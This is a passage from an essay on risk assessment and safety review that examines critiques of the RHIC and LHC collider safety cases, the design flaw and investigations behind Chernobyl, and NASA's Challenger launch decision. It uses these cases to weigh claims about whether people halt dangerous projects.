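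Criticizing the reviewers for changing their argument is partly unfair, since scientists should change an argument when one of its premises fails, and the 2008 version was by far the strongest. But the reviewers sounded just as sure in 1999 as in 2008, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether an argument would last.

### Adrian Kent and the "comfortable margin"

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, found the worst mistake. The Brookhaven reviewers had used the Moon's survival to put an upper limit on the chance of a strangelet disaster over RHIC's planned ten years. The limit depended on their assumptions about how collisions produce strangelets, and under two sets of assumptions it was about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000. The first version of their report said these limits left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent remarked in *A critical look at risk assessments for global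 catastrophes* (2003) that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1-in-10,000 limit on the chance of destroying the Earth.

In a note he added in 2015, Kent suggested how the reviewers might have made this mistake. If cosmic rays should have produced *n* dangerous strangelets on the Moon by now, the chance that the Moon would have survived is e^−*n*. If a disaster at RHIC were almost certain, *n* would be at least 10,000. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster, which could be mistaken for overwhelming evidence of safety. But *n* shrinks in proportion to the risk. If the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, *n* would be about 1 and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is very little evidence against a risk of that size.

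The reviewers withdrew the phrase after Kent's criticism. Their revised calculations also lowered the limits by a factor of ten, and they said they would not try to decide how much risk was acceptable. They had first suggested that cosmic-ray evidence was reassuring enough by itself, but now they stressed that theory alone excluded a disaster. They also saw no point in pursuing worst cases, since "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions".

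Kent objected to how physicists judged the limits on RHIC's risk, though he didn't claim that RHIC was dangerous and thought the true risk was exactly zero if current theory is right. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz had put the chance of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive, that limit allows an average of up to 120 deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The revised Brookhaven limit of 1 in 100,000 allows an average of up to 60,000 deaths. De Rujula thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent replied that a community that dislikes risk should treat a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as the certain loss of the average number.

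Kent also compared the limits with British rules on radioactive waste, which don't allow a risk of more than one in a million a year to the few people most exposed. Under the same standard for the whole population, the risk of catastrophe would have to be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If future generations count equally, his rough figure is 10⁻²². Others at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test", under which any risk smaller than that of an asteroid wiping out humanity would be acceptable. Kent objected that people don't usually accept an avoidable danger just because nature already imposes a bigger one.

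Kent may have set the standard too high. Any experiment has some tiny chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives, so counting only the dangers would rule out too many experiments. He partly accepted this, but pointed out that Brookhaven had claimed the risk was negligible and had not argued that the benefits justified it.

His proposals would solve part of the problem. He wanted scientists to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed an experiment, and to include experts with no stake in the outcome. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he also recommended that one team argue for safety while another looked for flaws.

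### The lawsuits

Walter Wagner, who wrote the letter to *Scientific American*, pressed his case with the reviewers and then in court. He and Kent corresponded with the Brookhaven group about a strangelet that might last long enough to be dangerous at RHIC but decay in space before a star could absorb it. The group accepted that such a strangelet would undermine Dar, De Rujula and Heinz's argument from stars. It rejected Wagner's suggestion that even a positive strangelet might grow by fusing with light elements. In one example, it calculated a fusion rate of about 10 to the power of minus 200,000 per second.

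In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued CERN and the American agencies that had helped pay for the LHC, asking a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on it until a further safety review was done. The judge dismissed the case that September, holding that the American contribution was too small for the US environmental law they relied on to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, partly because the feared harm was too speculative. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to halt the start-up, and Germany's constitutional court declined to hear a similar complaint.

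None of these courts decided whether the collider was safe. CERN was especially hard to stop through the courts because its member states had given it immunity from theirs by treaty, and an American judge could at most have stopped American help. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson criticised CERN's 2008 review for its lack of independence. It is unclear whether the lawsuit influenced that review, because Ellis and colleagues give the approaching start-up as the reason for it.

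### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Kent's corrections raise a question about every very small probability, which is how far to trust the reasoning behind it. Ord and colleagues answer with a standard formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the disaster, and A means that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, is the only number a safety report can give. In the second half of the formula, P(not A) is the chance that the argument has a flaw, and P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if it does.

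Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion (10⁻⁹). Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster. Then:

1. The sound argument contributes 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or about 10⁻⁹.
2. The possible flaw contributes 10⁻² × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵.
3. The total is about 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000.

This is 10,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. The total would hardly have changed if the report had claimed 10⁻²⁰. Nor would it change much for a report that called a disaster impossible, since that only sets P(X|A) to zero.

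One in a thousand is not a harsh estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best. They also count about 30 steps in the argument of Dar, De Rujula and Heinz. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, far larger than the risk it was meant to establish. The mistake could be in the calculation, in the model, as with Castle Bravo, or in the underlying theory.

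The most important number is the probability of disaster if the safety case is seriously flawed, and nobody knows how to estimate it. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would accept a risk from the LHC that averages out to 1,000 deaths, and that the safety case has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw. The probability of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume this without a separate argument, so they concluded that the 2008 review should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

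A physicist could reasonably put the probability of disaster far lower. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and the flaws in the Brookhaven case were all of this kind. Changing the assumptions about strangelet speeds weakened the evidence from the Moon but, as the Brookhaven reviewers pointed out, did not make a strangelet more likely. The formula could also be used to forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, with no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. Colliders are different because physicists had described ways they might cause harm, however improbable.

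The formula also shows what a good safety case looks like. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for making three arguments in sequence. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their charge and stop in the Sun. If they don't keep their charge either, the survival of dense stars rules out dangerous ones. If each argument had a 1-in-10 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 1,000. But the failures aren't fully independent, since a surprise that overturned Hawking's theory might also affect how black holes lose their charge.

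The LHC has collided protons in most years since late 2009 without harm. This is reassuring about the machine, but it can't settle the argument about method, because even with a one in 100,000 risk of disaster, the collisions would almost certainly have been harmless.

### What publication changed

Few people outside the Manhattan Project could examine its calculation before Trinity, and the report, LA-602, appeared only afterwards. The collider reviewers published their case in advance, and Kent, Tegmark, Bostrom and a determined litigant were among those who tested it. CERN gave Kent financial support while he wrote his critique. The LHC benefited most from this openness, because physicists had publicly doubted the simple cosmic-ray argument and even Hawking radiation, so Giddings and Mangano could fix the argument before the machine ran.

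But there was no reliable way for criticism to reach the people who made the decisions. Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly because of the first version of the Brookhaven report. He knew of no effort to seek approval again after the revision, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original. At CERN, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* records that the physicist Rainer Plaga raised further objections in 2008, and that Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of them in the days before the collider's planned start.

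Shared ownership did not make the review more independent either. The American government ran Brookhaven alone and many European states ran CERN together, but each laboratory's management chose the reviewers and received their report. If anything, Brookhaven's panel was more independent of its laboratory than CERN's was. Many outsiders examined the LHC's safety case, but none had the authority to stop the collider.

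## Soviet reactors and the warnings before Chernobyl

CERN made its safety case public before its collider started, but hardly anyone outside a few Soviet ministries and institutes could have read one for the RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The reactor's designers had known for more than two years that an emergency shutdown could, in some conditions, make the power rise. The operators who pressed the shutdown button that night didn't know this.

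The explosion and fires released at least 5% of the reactor's core, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. Two workers died that night, and acute radiation syndrome killed 28 more people within weeks. The association, which represents the nuclear industry, also counts about 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal. Other estimates of the eventual death toll are much higher.

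The fullest account of the causes is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. In it, the agency's safety advisers revised their 1986 report and published two Soviet investigations. The first was by a commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, which the Soviet nuclear regulator set up in 1990. The second was by a working group that included the directors of the institutes responsible for the reactor's design and physics. The regulator had a motive to blame the designers, and the designers had a motive to blame the operators, so anything both groups accepted is probably true. Both accepted that the shutdown system was too slow and could briefly speed up the reaction.

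### How an RBMK works

RBMK is a Russian abbreviation for "high-power channel reactor". According to the European Nuclear Society, no other reactor type combines graphite with cooling water in the same way, and the Soviet Union never built an RBMK abroad.

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei. Each split releases neutrons, which split other nuclei more readily if something slows them down first. In an RBMK, graphite slows them. The core is a stack of graphite blocks 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across, with about 1,660 vertical tubes of uranium fuel running through it. Water boils as it flows up through the tubes, and the steam drives the turbines.

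In most of the world's power reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. If the water boils away, the neutrons stay fast and the reaction fades. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons even if the water boils away, and the water's main effect on the reaction is to absorb some of them. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction speeds up and makes more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the effect of extra steam on the reaction is the void coefficient. In an RBMK with partly used fuel, this coefficient was positive.

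The danger depends on the size of the effect. Nearly all the neutrons from a split nucleus appear at once, but a small share, called β and well under 1%, come seconds later from the fragments. These late neutrons slow the reaction enough for machinery to control it. If a disturbance adds more than one β to the reaction, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second.

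The RBMK's designers calculated that losing the cooling water would at first add about 2β of reactivity, but that the effect would turn negative as the last of the water went and the reactor would shut itself down. They therefore didn't consider how to stop it after a leak. Calculations from 1980 onwards gave about 5β, which would make the reactor run away. Measurements at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, had already pointed in that direction. The void coefficient there was slightly negative with fresh fuel and 211 extra neutron absorbers in the core, but about +5β with older fuel and only 32 absorbers. The designers had accepted a high positive value because it let them get more energy out of each load of fuel.

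Operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods that absorb neutrons. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, which kept water out of the channel when the rod was up. The graphite was shorter than the core, so when an operator withdrew a rod completely, its graphite sat in the middle with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod went back down, the graphite pushed out the lower column of water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up for the first few seconds.

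One rod made little difference, but it was dangerous to have nearly all the rods up, because they would push out their water together when lowered. The 1965 draft design had avoided this with absorbers as long as the core, and had set aside 68 rods for emergencies. Later versions shortened the absorbers to 5 metres and cut the number of emergency rods to a little over 20.

Operators followed a figure called the operating reactivity margin, which expresses how much absorption is still in the core as a number of fully inserted rods. The normal margin was 26 to 30, and at 15 the rules told operators to shut the reactor down. Shteynberg's commission described what the shutdown system could do at three levels:

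| Rods' worth of absorption in the core | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 | Strong braking |
| About 15 | Less than 1β of braking in the first six seconds |
| 7 | Speeds up the reaction for the first eight seconds |

Fully inserting the control rods took 18 seconds in every case. The operators had no dial for the operating reactivity margin. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. Their manual described the margin as a guide to spreading power evenly through the core, and did not explain that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

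### The accident at Leningrad and the discovery at Ignalina

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel broke in the first reactor at Leningrad and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. The Ministry for Intermediate Sized Machinery, which ran the Soviet nuclear weapons industry and had been responsible for the RBMK's design, set up a commission to examine the reactor's safety. Shteynberg's commission later concluded from the May 1976 papers of the ministry's commission that its members had understood the real cause to be the design. The operators had also let the reactivity margin fall well below 15 rods before the accident, as the operators at Chernobyl later did.

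The Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow, the RBMK's scientific manager, told the 1976 group that the reactor needed an additional, faster shutdown system. The group recommended sending Kurchatov's calculations to the design institute, the Scientific Research and Design Institute for Power Technology, for further study. Nobody installed such a system until after Chernobyl. In 1977 the chief design engineer proposed that in an emergency the short rods that enter the core from below should also go in, which would have offset the rise in power at the bottom of the core. Most plants, including Chernobyl's fourth unit, never adopted this.

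In 1980 a study by the design institute listed the dangers. A low margin and heavily used fuel both pushed the reactor's feedback in the positive direction. At low power, the reaction in one part of the core could become more than ten times as intense as the average. The IAEA's advisers later counted a 1982 fuel failure in Chernobyl's first unit as another sign of weakness.

In November and December 1983, engineers starting up a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, measured the effect of the control rods directly and found that inserting them could increase the reaction. Those starting up Chernobyl's fourth unit, which later exploded, saw the same effect that winter.

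The Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter of 23 December that a shutdown from reduced power might speed up the reaction, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangers. The engineers who had run the start-ups proposed redesigning the rods to remove the lower column of water, and limiting the number that operators could fully withdraw until then. In February 1984 the design institute told the other organisations and every plant with an RBMK that it intended to limit full withdrawal to 150 rods and require the rest to stay at least half a metre in.

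It never imposed the limit or redesigned the rods. The IAEA's advisers wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten". The limit would not have been enough anyway. Shteynberg's commission calculated that the limit would have allowed a margin of three to five rods, well below the 15 at which the rules already required a shutdown.

The chief designers, the Kurchatov Institute and the ministry behind them all knew something was wrong, and by 1984 the plants had received at least a letter about it. Yet nobody changed the operating manual or explained to the operators why the margin mattered. INSAG-7 offers several explanations. Many specialists thought the conditions in which the effect would matter could never arise. The designers knew about the flaw but hadn't calculated how bad its consequences might be. Soviet computers were poor, and the three-dimensional models needed for the calculation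 became available only shortly before the accident. Also, because the designers had never declared that the reactor broke any safety rules, nobody had written instructions to compensate.

Secrecy explains the Leningrad case better. Operators of other RBMK plants never learned the real cause of that accident, and Chernobyl's staff didn't know what had happened there. The weapons industry had long kept its accidents secret. In September 1957 a tank of liquid nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, a plutonium plant in the southern Urals, after its cooling system failed. The authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area, but the Soviet government didn't admit the accident until 1989.

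### The night of 25 to 26 April 1986

If a nuclear plant loses its outside electricity, the pumps that cool the reactor lose power until backup generators take over. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops, and the engineers wanted to use this energy to run the pumps in the meantime. The chief design engineer had proposed the idea in 1976. The plant should have tested it before the fourth unit began operating in December 1983, but did not. The managers planned to test it during a routine shutdown in April 1986, with the reactor at about 700 megawatts (MW) of heat, a little over a fifth of full power.

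The staff at Chernobyl treated the test that led to the accident as an electrical test, although it involved disconnecting safety equipment and changing the supply to the cooling pumps. The rules didn't require approval from the reactor's designers or the regulator. Shteynberg's commission thought such tests should need approval from both.

| Time | Heat output | Margin, in rods | What happened |
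|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Close to 3,200 MW | 31 | Operators began to reduce power |
| 07:10 | About 1,500 MW | 13 | Margin below the limit of 15, but operators kept the reactor running |
| 14:00 | About half power | Not recorded | Operators disconnected the emergency cooling system; the Kiev grid controller asked them to postpone the test |
| 23:10 | About half power | 26 | Operators resumed the reduction |
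| 26 April, 00:28 | 500 MW, falling to 30 | Not recorded | Power collapsed during a change of control system |
| About 01:00 | 200 MW | Not recorded | Operators steadied the reactor |
| 01:22:30 | 200 MW | 8 | Last computer record before the test |
| 01:23:04 | 200 MW | Not recorded | Test began |
| 01:23:40 | 200 MW | Not recorded | Operator pressed the emergency shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | Over 530 MW | Not recorded | Power alarms went off |

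The low reading at 07:10 may be partly an error, because the computer program was leaving out 12 rods and the operators had noted in the log that it was unreliable. The final figure of 8 is more reliable, but nobody in the control room saw it, because specialists at another plant calculated it from the magnetic tape after the accident.

The drop in power at 00:28 made the reactor much harder to manage. A reactor produces xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons, and keeps producing it for hours after the power drops. To raise the power again, the operators had to withdraw more and more control rods. They reached only 200 MW and went ahead with the test at that level.

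Nobody had analysed the reactor's safety at such low power. The control system's detectors inside the core did not work at that level, and those outside were level with its middle, so they couldn't show whether the power was concentrated at the top or the bottom. The IAEA's advisers wrote that an operator in this position might need to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, relying mostly on experience and intuition. By then the xenon in the middle had almost separated the core into two reactors, one above the other. As the test plan required, the operators were also running eight pumps instead of the usual six. The water entering the core was only about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power would produce a lot of steam.

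For the first 36 seconds of the test, no instrument reading required anyone to act. Then the senior reactor engineer pressed the emergency button, for reasons nobody has established. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so they took about three seconds to push the water out of the bottom of their channels. The first power alarms came three seconds after he pressed the button.

In one Soviet model, the power rose to between 31 and 64 times its starting level within about six and a half seconds, reaching two to four times the reactor's full power. Most of that power was in the lowest 2 metres of the core, where the fuel broke up and burst the tubes around it. The designers had built the space around the core to withstand two tubes bursting at once. More than two burst, and the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover, which tore apart the remaining tubes and jammed the control rods about half-way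 down.

Not everyone accepts that the control rods alone caused the explosion. The design institute argued in 1990 that something else, perhaps a pump failure, must have added to the reaction. That would have spread the blame more widely, but Shteynberg's commission replied that nobody had produced proof of it in four years. In 1986 the Kurchatov Institute had compared 13 explanations with the recorded data, and only the rods fitted. INSAG declined to choose, because a reactor with that flaw was unacceptable whether or not the flaw caused this explosion. That is a reasonable view for judging the designers, but it leaves the cause of the explosion unsettled.

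### What the advisers changed their minds about

Some Soviet experts identified the cause quickly. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's group on the safety of these reactors, wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the reactor's design had caused the accident, not the operators' actions. He sent the same argument to the country's leaders on 9 May. That day the Soviet government told the IAEA's director general, who was visiting Moscow, that it was willing to share information about the accident.

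The official account left out what Volkov had found. In June, Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of an official scientific council that reduced the causes to mistakes by the staff. His institute was the reactor's scientific manager, so he was presiding over a judgement of its work. In August, a Soviet delegation led by his deputy, Valery Legasov, took the council's version to an expert meeting in Vienna, in the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's report *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986). The Soviet experts attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff and didn't mention what the control rods did at the start of a shutdown.

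INSAG found this plausible. Its first report, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, was an "agreed report" prepared jointly with the Soviet team. Western nuclear specialists had reason to welcome it because, according to Nuclear Engineering International, they were anxious to reassure the public that such an accident couldn't happen at home. They emphasised the RBMK's differences from Western reactors, but also repeated the Soviet investigators' main points about human error.

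In 1992 the advisers went back over the violations they had listed six years earlier, and several turned out not to be violations:

- INSAG-1 stated that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 MW for long. They contained no such ban. The advisers had relied on what Soviet experts told them during the week after the meeting.
- Running eight pumps broke no rule either, though the flow through some of them was too high.
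- The operators had switched off an automatic shutdown that would have acted when the turbines stopped. The procedures required this at low power. INSAG-1 claimed that leaving it on would have saved the reactor, but INSAG-7 concluded that it might well have caused the explosion a little sooner.
- Disconnecting the emergency cooling was part of the approved test plan. It probably made no difference to the accident, but the advisers still thought it showed a poor attitude to run a reactor at half power for about 11 hours without it.

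The operators had let the margin fall too low. But they thought the limit was meant to help them balance the power, and had no reason to suspect that breaking it would disable the shutdown system. Shteynberg's commission added that the reactor could have reached the same state without any mistake by the staff. If an automatic system had cut the reactor from full power to 200 or 300 MW, as the procedures allowed, the margin could have fallen below 15 within about an hour, and the next shutdown might have destroyed the reactor.

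A Soviet psychological study found that Chernobyl's staff were typical of the country's nuclear workers. This is evidence that the plant's crew was not unusually careless, but it is consistent with carelessness across the whole industry.

INSAG still criticised the operators, most severely for changing the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power and knew the reactor was in an abnormal state. It also extended its original criticism of safety culture beyond the plant to the designers, the builders and the regulator.

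Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and went to prison for it, thought INSAG had still got the physics wrong. Writing in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995, he rejected the claim that the high flow had brought the water at the bottom of the core close to boiling, and said he had told the IAEA so in 1987. He had an obvious interest, but INSAG also warned that its conclusions might change again.

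### Had the operators aborted the test three times?

The argument about embarrassment on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies relies on INSAG-7 for the three aborted tests, but Shteynberg's commission gives a different account there. Engineers carried out the test at the third unit in 1982 and found that the slowing turbine couldn't supply suitable current for long enough, and that its regulating equipment needed improvement. They tested again with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. The commission doesn't give the results of those two tests, but they evidently hadn't resolved the problem, since the plant was testing again in 1986.

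The engineers ran the earlier tests, and at least the first one failed. The commission does not mention anyone calling off a test as a precaution. The only postponement in its account came on 25 April, when the Kiev grid controller asked for one for reasons unrelated to the reactor's safety.

Repeated failure can also make people reluctant to stop. Shteynberg's commission described a system of bonuses and penalties that favoured production over safety, and blamed some of that night's violations on a habit of reaching the set goal "at all costs". The operators carried on after the power collapsed at 00:28, when they should have stopped. This supports a weaker claim, that people press on to finish what they have started.

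But by then stopping was dangerous too. The commission thought that from about 00:30 nobody could have used the emergency shutdown without damaging the core, although it wanted further studies to confirm this. If it was right, an operator who refused the test and pressed the button might have destroyed the reactor an hour earlier. The operator wouldn't have known the risk, because the designers had left it out of the manual. Yudkowsky and Soares are looking for someone willing to say no, but Chernobyl mostly shows how little that helps when the person doesn't know what is dangerous.

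### How much was due to state ownership

The most direct cause outside the engineering was the lack of an independent regulator. Soviet safety rules were sensible. They required a fast and reliable shutdown system, and designers had to list every departure from the rules and get permission for it. Shteynberg's commission found that the reactor violated nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations. The designers listed none of these violations, and three state bodies still approved their safety report in 1975. One of the three, the committee for nuclear safety, was then a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. It became a separate body only about three years before the accident, and even then it belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and generated the power.

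A better regulator might still have missed how bad the flaw was, since nobody had done the calculations. But if steam could speed up the reaction, the rules required the designers to prove that the reactor was safe, and an independent reader would have noticed that the proof was missing, even without finding the flaw.

State ownership made this arrangement easy, because ministries of one government designed the reactor, built the plants, ran them and approved the results. It also did not remove the pressure to produce. When Soviet planners chose a reactor for Chernobyl, the RBMK ranked worst of three designs on engineering and economic grounds. The ministries first picked a gas-cooled reactor, then switched to the RBMK in 1969 because its equipment was easier to get. Its designers wrote that a traditional shutdown system, which drops the control rods at any emergency signal, would be "unacceptable"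 for plants that supplied so much of the local grid's power. They built one that usually lowered the power gradually and kept the plant running. A private company might have chosen the same shutdown system to protect its income.

The Soviet government that built the RBMK also built the WWER, a power reactor whose operators could safely withdraw all the manual control rods. Ownership can't explain the difference between the two. A government can also own reactors and let a separate body license them. According to the European Nuclear Society, the RBMK could not have been licensed anywhere else because of its design. The Soviet system failed partly because it divided responsibility so that nobody held all of it. Ministries made the important decisions and the plants carried them out. Shteynberg's commission wrote that repeated reorganisations had left dangerous facilities "for which no one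 is responsible".

The military background mattered less directly. Four years after the accident, specialists from the Kurchatov Institute admitted that long experience with military reactors, which they described as accident-free, had taught them to rely on written instructions. They believed that a reactor was safe if its instructions were correct, and this led them to give operators work that automatic equipment should have done. Their belief also depended on a safety record that outsiders could not check.

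Secrecy does more to explain why the flaw lasted so long, but only partly, because the design institute's 1984 letter went to every RBMK plant and nothing came of it. Secrecy did make it less likely that someone with no stake in the reactor would examine it. After the Vienna meeting, Western analysts tried to reproduce the explosion from the Soviet data and found that steam alone didn't account for it. They suggested the rods as another cause, apparently before anyone had done so in public, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. Foreign physicists had needed about a year and some incomplete data to find a flaw that Soviet institutes had known about since 1983. But many experts from the same countries had been at the IAEA meeting in Vienna the year before and had accepted a report that omitted the flaw. Their countries' membership in the IAEA hadn't helped them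 until they had data they could check for themselves.

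## NASA's decisions before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

NASA lost two Space Shuttles, Challenger on 28 January 1986 and Columbia on 1 February 2003, with seven astronauts aboard each. In both cases engineers had voiced concern about the fault that killed the crew. This happened even though NASA answered to an elected Congress and a free press, and its engineers could argue with their managers without fear of prison. The designers of the Soviet reactors, by contrast, worked in secret under a government that rarely admitted accidents.

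President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate the Challenger accident. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) includes long stretches of testimony from the people who made the decision to launch.

### How a cold joint leaks

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the Shuttle off the pad. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in steel sections that workers stacked at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, shielded by heat-resistant putty, ran around each joint between sections to keep the burning gas in. At ignition, the gas pressure was meant to push the first ring into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second, with the second ring as a backup.

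Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. But a 1977 test showed that pressure bent the joint open instead of closing it. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, recommended a redesign. He then drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring in a booster joint to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 millimetres). NASA never found worse damage to a first ring in this kind of joint on any booster it recovered, but nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next launch. In December 1982 the Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had bent, so the failure of the first ring alone could destroy the Shuttle. NASA's rules required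 a backup, but headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. Two officials told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

Cold made the problem worse because it stiffened the rubber, making it slower to fill a gap as it opened. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared this to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. On the coldest launch before Challenger's, in January 1985, the joints were at 53°F (12°C), and soot got past the first ring in two of them. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, just below freezing. A seal in the right booster failed, and the Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off.

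### The night before the launch

Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard the forecast on the afternoon of 27 January. That evening they held a teleconference with Marshall and the launch site, the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled", though he added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April.

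Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot, which seemed to show that temperature didn't matter. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked far more, but he had no measurements to prove that cold was the cause. The comparison left out the flights without damage. The commission's table of past launches shows that all four flights with joints below 65°F had heat damage or soot in a joint between booster sections, compared with three of about 20 warmer flights. *Reflections on safety* notes that the commission found nobody had carefully analysed this history.

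Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until, by Boisjoly's account, they realised nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching. Thiokol rejoined the call to give that recommendation, and nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed.

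Lund later said that Thiokol usually had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night "the roles kind of switched", and he felt he had to prove that the booster would fail, which he couldn't do. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their advice to please a major customer. MacAskill's design also relies on contractors. Their engineers may see a danger clearly, but their managers would still depend on a customer who wants to go ahead.

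Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, didn't pass the warning on to the officials responsible for the launch. At about 11:30 that night they phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole Shuttle program, about bad weather facing the booster recovery ships. They didn't mention the O-rings, which Mulloy considered a problem for his own level and already solved. Aldrich testified that he hadn't known about Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and NASA's head of space flight. The Rogers Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

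The commission thought it highly unlikely that these senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. I'm less sure, because a different warning did reach Aldrich the next morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part that carries the crew), told him it couldn't assure him it was safe to fly with so much ice on the launch pad. NASA's own engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich went ahead. Rockwell never clearly opposed the launch, and the ice didn't cause the accident. But the commission noticed that NASA again seemed to want proof that launching was dangerous.

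### Whether delays had exhausted NASA's patience

The launch had already slipped several times, as the Rogers Commission recorded:

| Date of decision | Launch moved to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December | 23 January, from the 22nd | The previous Shuttle mission was late, which delayed crew simulations |
| 22 January | 25 January, then the 26th | Work at Kennedy that the late mission had held up |
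| 25 January | 27 January | Bad weather forecast for the 26th |
| 27 January | 28 January | A faulty hatch handle, then high crosswinds |

These delays are the basis for the claim, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people won't call something off a fourth time. The testimony is mostly evidence against that claim. Besides Hardy, another Marshall manager, Judson Lovingood, had told Reinartz that NASA shouldn't launch if Thiokol persisted in its objection. So if Thiokol had held firm, NASA would probably have postponed again. Managers also held lift-off for two hours on the final morning, partly to let ice melt. NASA had repeatedly postponed the previous mission too, from the third week of December to 12 January, with a failed attempt on 6 January.

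Schedule pressure came more from the program's yearly targets than from embarrassment about one mission. NASA planned to fly 24 missions a year by 1990. Its nine flights in 1985 had already strained its staff, and it had scheduled 15 for 1986. The Rogers Commission found that spare parts were so scarce that workers had taken 45 from other orbiters to get Challenger ready. Mulloy's remark about April fits this explanation. One more day's delay would have mattered little, but a rule against cold launches could have kept NASA from launching for weeks every winter.

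The press reported rumours that the White House had wanted Challenger in orbit for the president's State of the Union address. Everyone involved in the decision to launch denied under oath that there had been outside pressure, and the commission found no evidence of it.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a Nobel laureate in physics, served on the commission and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. In it he compared estimates by NASA's working engineers and managers of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on any one flight. The engineers' estimates were around 1 in 100, and the managers' were around 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

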